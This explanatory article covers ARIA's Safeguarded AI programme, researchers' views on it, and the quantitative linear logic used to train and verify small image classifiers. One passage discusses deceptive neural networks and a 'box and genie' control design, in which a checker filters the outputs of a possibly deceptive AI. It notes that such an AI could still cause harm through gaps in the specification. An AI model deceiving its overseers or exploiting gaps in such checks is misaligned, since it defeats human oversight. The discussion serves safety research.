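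The 300-page account does not seem to be public, though it may exist in draft, or it may be late. ARIA has wanted such a document from the start, and in May 2026 Ammann still described it as something the programme aimed to deliver. At a Topos seminar that August, Nachmany (*Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, 2026) still referred the audience to the 2025 paper by Libkind and Myers. The underlying mathematics is also still changing. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which Myers co-wrote, appeared in July and recasts part of the 2025 approach.

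The programme has changed further since then. Dalrymple became its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as director. The original plan was partly meant to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers, but Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as power grids, although grids remain on its list of later applications.

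### "Next-gen control theory"

Capucci's fullest public statement on AI is a comment from August 2025, when 50 category theorists and software engineers from the programme met in Bristol. Baez (2025) wrote in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* that he was following it with "profoundly mixed emotions". Capucci replied that he was part of the programme, and that this was the kind of AI that could realistically change things for the better in the short to medium term. He contrasted it with "glorified chatbots and automated misinformation", and complained that generative AI companies had taken over the public idea of what AI is.

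He described the work as "next-gen control theory", which would use machine learning to run processes where mistakes are dangerous. His example was balancing electric grids. Human experts do most of this now, and he thinks much of the shift to clean energy depends on getting it right. He said that much of the toolkit combines things that already exist, and that the innovation is mostly in doing it all at once.

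Dalrymple described the programme as a safe way to use a dangerously capable AI, whereas Capucci wrote about running grids and factories better. The same mathematics could serve both purposes, but Capucci gives no view in his comment on whether AI might cause human extinction or how soon very powerful AI will arrive. He does not appear to have set out his position at similar length since. ARIA's turn to cybersecurity has also made his main example a lower priority for the programme.

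Capucci accepted that others could misuse the work. He argued that category theorists work at a level of abstraction where they cannot rule out harmful uses. But he thought that retreating into an ivory tower would waste the privilege and resources that society has given them. He thought they should present their work in ways that encourage good applications, and be politically active. He expected the work to do more good than harm, but allowed that he might be "young and delusional".

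In an earlier post, Baez said he avoids AI partly because it is fashionable and partly because people mainly use it to make the rich and powerful richer and more powerful. In the August discussion he agreed that it is safer, on average, for category theorists to work on safeguards than on making AI more powerful. But he pointed out that they have other options, such as measuring biodiversity or modelling epidemics, which is what he does.

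Baez also admitted that this had not kept his work out of AI. His mathematics for joining systems, which his team uses to model epidemics, had helped to inspire DOTS. That is good evidence for Capucci's claim that mathematicians can't control where such general tools end up. Baez was still torn between steering powerful mathematics towards good uses and avoiding it altogether, and he felt that working only on something harmless, like music theory, would be shirking his responsibility.

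Capucci's remedy looks weak for a toolkit that anyone can download. Dalrymple said ARIA would release it as open source, and he hoped leading AI companies would use it to train their next models to reason formally. Those models might write safer software, but they would also be more capable in general. Presenting the work well will not change that, so the remedy depends mostly on Capucci's other suggestion, political action, and he did not say what kind.

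A commenter called Alex raised a more technical worry, that the programme seemed to treat neural networks as black boxes and filter their outputs. Alex thought this was not enough, because networks can be deceptive, and wanted a theory of what happens inside them. Baez answered that Dalrymple was designing the box, not the genie inside it. The box lets an answer out only if it passes a check, however the genie works.

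That is a good reply about proofs, because a deceptive AI can't get a false proof past a sound checker. But it could still do harm through something the world model or specification leaves out, and the risk grows if AI helps write them. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The thesis also concedes that the benefit of using AI in this work still depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is. Capucci's comment, posted after Alex's, did not address deception.

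## What is quantitative linear logic, and does it help neural networks obey rules?

Capucci's own ARIA project is about checking that a design is safe, but the one he collaborates on also tries to change what a neural network learns. It uses quantitative linear logic (QLL), which turns a rule into a number that training can reduce. After training, a separate program tries to prove that the network obeys the rule. In tests on small image classifiers, networks trained with QLL passed this check far more often on some rules than networks trained with rival logics. On other rules, they passed about equally often.

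### From a rule to a number

A common rule for image classifiers is robustness, which means that a small change to the image must not change the answer. Komendantskaya (2025) explains in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that even very accurate networks break this rule. A change too small for a person to notice can alter the answer, so a self-driving car might fail to recognise a pedestrian. Networks can't learn the rule from data alone, because it covers every image close to a training image, and almost none of those are in the data.

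Gradient descent lowers a loss in small steps, but knowing only whether the rule is true or false doesn't show which way to step. A differentiable logic solves this by translating the rule into arithmetic. For example, "the score for 7 is at least as high as the score for 1" becomes the score for 1 minus the score for 7, which is zero or less when the statement is true. The logic also needs an arithmetic operation for each connective, such as "and" and "or".

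Training then adds the rule's loss to the usual loss for wrong answers. Each step searches for the nearby image that breaks the rule most badly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that image.

A good operation for "and" is surprisingly hard to find. Suppose lower values mean truer statements, and A and B have the values 1 and 3. The obvious choice is the maximum, 3, since "A and B" is only as true as the less true of the two. But a small change to A's value leaves the maximum at 3, so training gets no signal about A.

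In 2020 Peter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas proved that no operation on the real numbers has all three of these properties:

- It is idempotent, so "A and A" has the same value as A.
- It is associative, so the grouping of a long list of statements doesn't matter.
- It is "shadow-lifting", meaning that it is smooth and strictly increases with each input, so neither input hides the other.

The values 1 and 3 illustrate the clash. Let c be the value of "1 and 3". By associativity, "1 and c" equals "(1 and 1) and 3", which is c by idempotence. Idempotence also makes "c and c" equal to c, so "1 and c" equals "c and c". If the operation strictly increases with its first input, c must be 1. The same argument for the second input shows that c is 3, which is a contradiction.

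Every differentiable logic must therefore lack at least one desirable property. Gödel logic, a fuzzy logic with truth values from 0 to 1, uses the minimum as its "and", so it lacks shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity in their own method for signal temporal logic (STL). DL2, an early differentiable logic for machine learning, uses addition as its "and", so "A and A" has twice the value of A.

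### The soft "and" and "or"

QLL also gives up idempotence, but it limits the error. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) describe the version used for training in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. Values run from minus infinity (completely true) to plus infinity (completely false), and anything at or below zero counts as true. Negation changes the sign, and "A implies B" is B minus A.

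The template is linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. It treats statements as resources that people can't freely copy or discard, and it has two kinds of "and". One joins independent statements, and in QLL this is ordinary addition, like adding the costs of two purchases. The other joins statements that share the same context, and it comes with a matching "or". The rules in the experiments use this pair:

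- a and b = (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))
- a or b = −(1/p) log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

The number p is the hardness. As p grows, "and" approaches the maximum and "or" approaches the minimum:

| Hardness p | 1 and 3 | 1 or 3 | 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.13 | 0.87 | 2.69 |
| 2 | 3.01 | 0.99 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.07 |
| Infinite | 3 | 1 | 2 |

At p = 1, a tiny increase in the 3 raises "1 and 3" by 0.88 times as much, while a tiny increase in the 1 raises it by 0.12 times as much. Training therefore mainly improves the statement that is further from true, but also improves the other. For "or", the two factors swap, because the easiest way to make "A or B" true is to improve whichever is closer to true.

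In the last column, "2 and 2" should be 2, but it is too high by log 2 divided by p, which is 0.69 at p = 1 and 0.07 at p = 10. The soft "and" is therefore slightly too strict. Two statements at −0.5 are both true, but at p = 1 their "and" is 0.19, which counts as false. The soft "or" is too lenient, since two false statements at 0.5 combine to −0.19, which counts as true. A rule that contains "or" can therefore be broken even when the loss is low, so the final check has to use the hard versions.

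### Proofs that come in degrees

DL2's loss is provably zero if and only if the network satisfies the rule, but training almost never gets the loss to exactly zero. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci and colleagues argue that the problem is treating satisfaction as yes-or-no. Two networks can behave almost identically and still get opposite verdicts if one stays just inside a limit and the other goes just over it.

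They therefore give proofs degrees. In his November 2025 seminar, Capucci distinguished this from a logic that is merely about real numbers. Fuzzy logic, for example, lets a statement be partly true, but a proof is still either valid or not. In QLL, each starting point of a proof has a degree, each step has an operation for combining degrees, and a statement's degree of provability is that of its best proof.

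The step from "A or A" to A is valid in ordinary logic, but in quantitative linear logic it has only degree ½ at p = 1. A proof has to cover both cases, and each case, "A, therefore A", has degree 1, so the combined degree is 1/(1 + 1) = ½. This is the failure of idempotence again, since −log ½ is 0.69. At p = 10 the degree is 0.93, and it approaches 1 as p grows.

Capucci and colleagues prove that QLL keeps the main features of a well-behaved logic, including cut elimination. A cut is a step that proves a lemma and then uses it to prove something else. They show how to remove the cuts from any proof without lowering its degree. A proof without cuts contains only pieces of the statement it proves, so there are finitely many proofs to compare, and a computer can find the statement's exact degree. Cut elimination also implies that falsehood has degree 0, so the logic is consistent. Janis Bailitis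 and others have since formalised QLL and its cut elimination in Rocq, a program that checks proofs.

Another theorem connects QLL to ordinary linear logic. As p grows, the degree of any statement approaches its degree in the hard version of QLL, where a statement has degree 1 or more exactly when it has a proof in linear logic.

The adequacy theorem connects the logic to training. For a single image, if the network's scores and the correct label are the starting points of proofs, the rule is provable to degree e^(−loss). A loss of 0 gives degree 1, a loss of 0.69 gives about ½, and a loss of 2 gives about 0.14. Lowering the loss therefore always makes the rule more provable.

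Capucci and colleagues define the degree to which a network satisfies a rule as e^(−loss), so their theorem establishes only that the best proof reaches exactly that degree. It does not show that training will find a low loss, or that a low loss at one image guarantees a low loss at nearby images. The theorem also requires an extra rule of inference, whose logical status they call their most pressing puzzle.

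### Rules about every image

So far the theory covers only propositional rules, which join a finite number of basic statements with connectives. "The correct digit has the highest score" is such a rule, because it means ten comparisons joined by "and". But robustness is about every image within a certain distance, and there are infinitely many. The logic can't yet express "every", so the search for the worst image handles that part separately.

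Capucci had already proposed a way to bring it inside in *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning* (2024), which returns to the mix of logic and probability in his Padua thesis. He interprets "some" and "every" as p-means. A p-mean is calculated by raising each degree of truth to the power p, averaging the results, and taking the p-th root. It is close to the highest degree when p is large and positive, which suits "some", and close to the lowest when p is large and negative, which suits "every".

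Suppose a rule has degree 2 at three images and ½ at a fourth, and a degree of 1 or more counts as true. At p = −1 the mean is 1.14, so the network passes the soft "every" despite failing on one image. At p = −10 the mean is 0.57, so it fails. Soft quantifiers are attractive for training because every image contributes to the result, but a safety guarantee needs the hard quantifier.

Capucci arrived at quantitative linear logic while trying to work out in what sense softmax is a soft version of argmax. Softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities, and argmax is the selection function that picks the option with the highest payoff in a game. He found a single formula that gives softmax under a soft interpretation and argmax under the usual one.

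Komendantskaya, who works with Capucci, called the proposal promising. She explained that, among several well-known fuzzy logics, only Gödel logic extends to "some" and "every" while staying sound and complete, but its connectives are unsuitable for gradient descent. But the 2024 proposal had no proof system, and Capucci reported that both his attempts to fit the new quantifiers into category theory's standard account of "some" and "every" had failed. *A Second Taste of Quantitative Logic* (Capucci, December 2025) sketched another construction. The 2026 theory paper still lists quantifiers as the next step.

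### Do the trained networks obey the rules?

Flinkow and colleagues compared QLL with DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics. They used two standard collections of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes, shoes and bags), and 340 of their own photographs of dice. They trained each network five times from different random starts. They then used the verifier Marabou on a random sample of test images to try to prove that the network obeyed the rule for every allowed change to each image.

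A proof is much stronger evidence that a network obeys a rule than a failed attack is. After a network was trained for robustness on MNIST with Gödel logic, an attack based on the same logic found no violation for 94.7% of test images. The verifier Marabou, which checked a sample of images, proved the rule for none of them and found violations for nearly all.

The table gives the average percentage of sampled images for which Marabou proved the rule. Where Flinkow and colleagues tried several levels of hardness, it shows each logic's result at the best level.

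| Rule | Images | QLL | DL2 | STL | No logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer keeps the highest score | MNIST | 46.0 | 10.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer keeps the highest score | Fashion-MNIST | 23.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No confusion between clothing and footwear | Fashion-MNIST | 97.4 | 31.0 | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Correct answer's score stays above a threshold | MNIST | 93.4 | 24.2 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
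| Correct answer's score stays above a threshold | Fashion-MNIST | 99.0 | 15.2 | 99.0 | 0 |
| Never predict two opposite faces | Dice | 82.9 | 13.5 | 82.4 | 12.4 |
| Predict exactly one of each opposite pair | Dice | 14.7 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 6.2 |

The fuzzy logics also scored 0 for robustness on MNIST, and on the dice they did about as badly as training with no logic.

Results varied a lot between runs. For robustness, QLL's standard deviation was 23.2 percentage points on MNIST and 9.6 on Fashion-MNIST. DL2's 10.4% on MNIST had a standard deviation of 21.6, so nearly all of it must have come from one of the five runs. The clothing result is steadier, at 97.4 ± 2.7% for QLL against 31.0 ± 19.0% for DL2. QLL's 97.4% is for p = 1, and its average drops to 87.2% at p = 5.

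Marabou also had a limit of 30 seconds per case, which left 30.0% of MNIST robustness cases undecided for QLL and 26.4% for DL2. Even if every undecided DL2 case were a success, DL2's average would be 36.8%, still below what Marabou proved for QLL. The same is true of the clothing rule, where DL2 would reach 67.6%.

Training with QLL lowered accuracy slightly. Networks trained for robustness with QLL classified 96.1% of MNIST images correctly, compared with 97.6% for networks trained without any logic. With the clothing rule, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 84.4%.

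### How much of this is due to the logic?

The threshold rule contains no "and" or "or", so it tests only the scale of values. QLL and STL get identical results on it, and both do far better than DL2. On DL2's scale, zero is the best possible value, so the training signal disappears as soon as the network satisfies the rule. QLL and STL values can go below zero, so training continues past that point and gives the network a safety margin. QLL and STL also get nearly the same results on the rule against predicting opposite faces of a die. QLL's clear advantage over STL is on robustness and clothing, where the rule joins several comparisons with "and".

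For robustness, though, QLL's loss is a form of cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. If yᵢ is the score for class i and c is the correct class, the rule requires yᵢ − y_c to be zero or less for every i. Joining these conditions with the soft "and" at p = 1 gives the logarithm of the sum of e^(yᵢ − y_c), which is exactly cross-entropy. The reported runs used p = 5, which gives a sharper version of the same loss. Reducing cross-entropy on the worst nearby image is ordinary adversarial training, a common defence that predates QLL.

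This is a good sign for the design, because Flinkow and colleagues wanted a logic built from operations that machine learning already uses. But their baseline had no adversarial training, so the results don't show that QLL makes networks more robust than ordinary adversarial training does. The clothing rule is better evidence for the logic, since its loss is not a standard one. A network that always ranks the correct class highest never mistakes a shirt for a shoe, though, so ordinary adversarial training would be a useful comparison there too.

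Flinkow and colleagues say their biggest theoretical limitation is that they can't adequately explain why QLL performs as it does. They have no theorem that turns a low training loss into a guarantee about the hard rule. Such a theorem would be valuable because verification is slow. On one desktop with a high-end graphics card, training all the networks took under four days and verifying them took almost nine.

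The networks were tiny, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels followed by two ordinary layers, and the images were 28 pixels square. Flinkow and colleagues kept the networks small so that Marabou could check them, and they call the experiments "purely demonstrative". They did not test language models, for which even writing down the rule would be difficult. "Do not help with a cyberattack" is not a comparison between ten scores, and there is no obvious distance within which every rewording of a request should get the same answer.

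Training with QLL does not require a verifier, so developers could try it on much larger networks. They would then have to judge the result by attacking the network, which can overstate how well it obeys the rules. Gödel logic appeared 94.7% successful in this kind of test.
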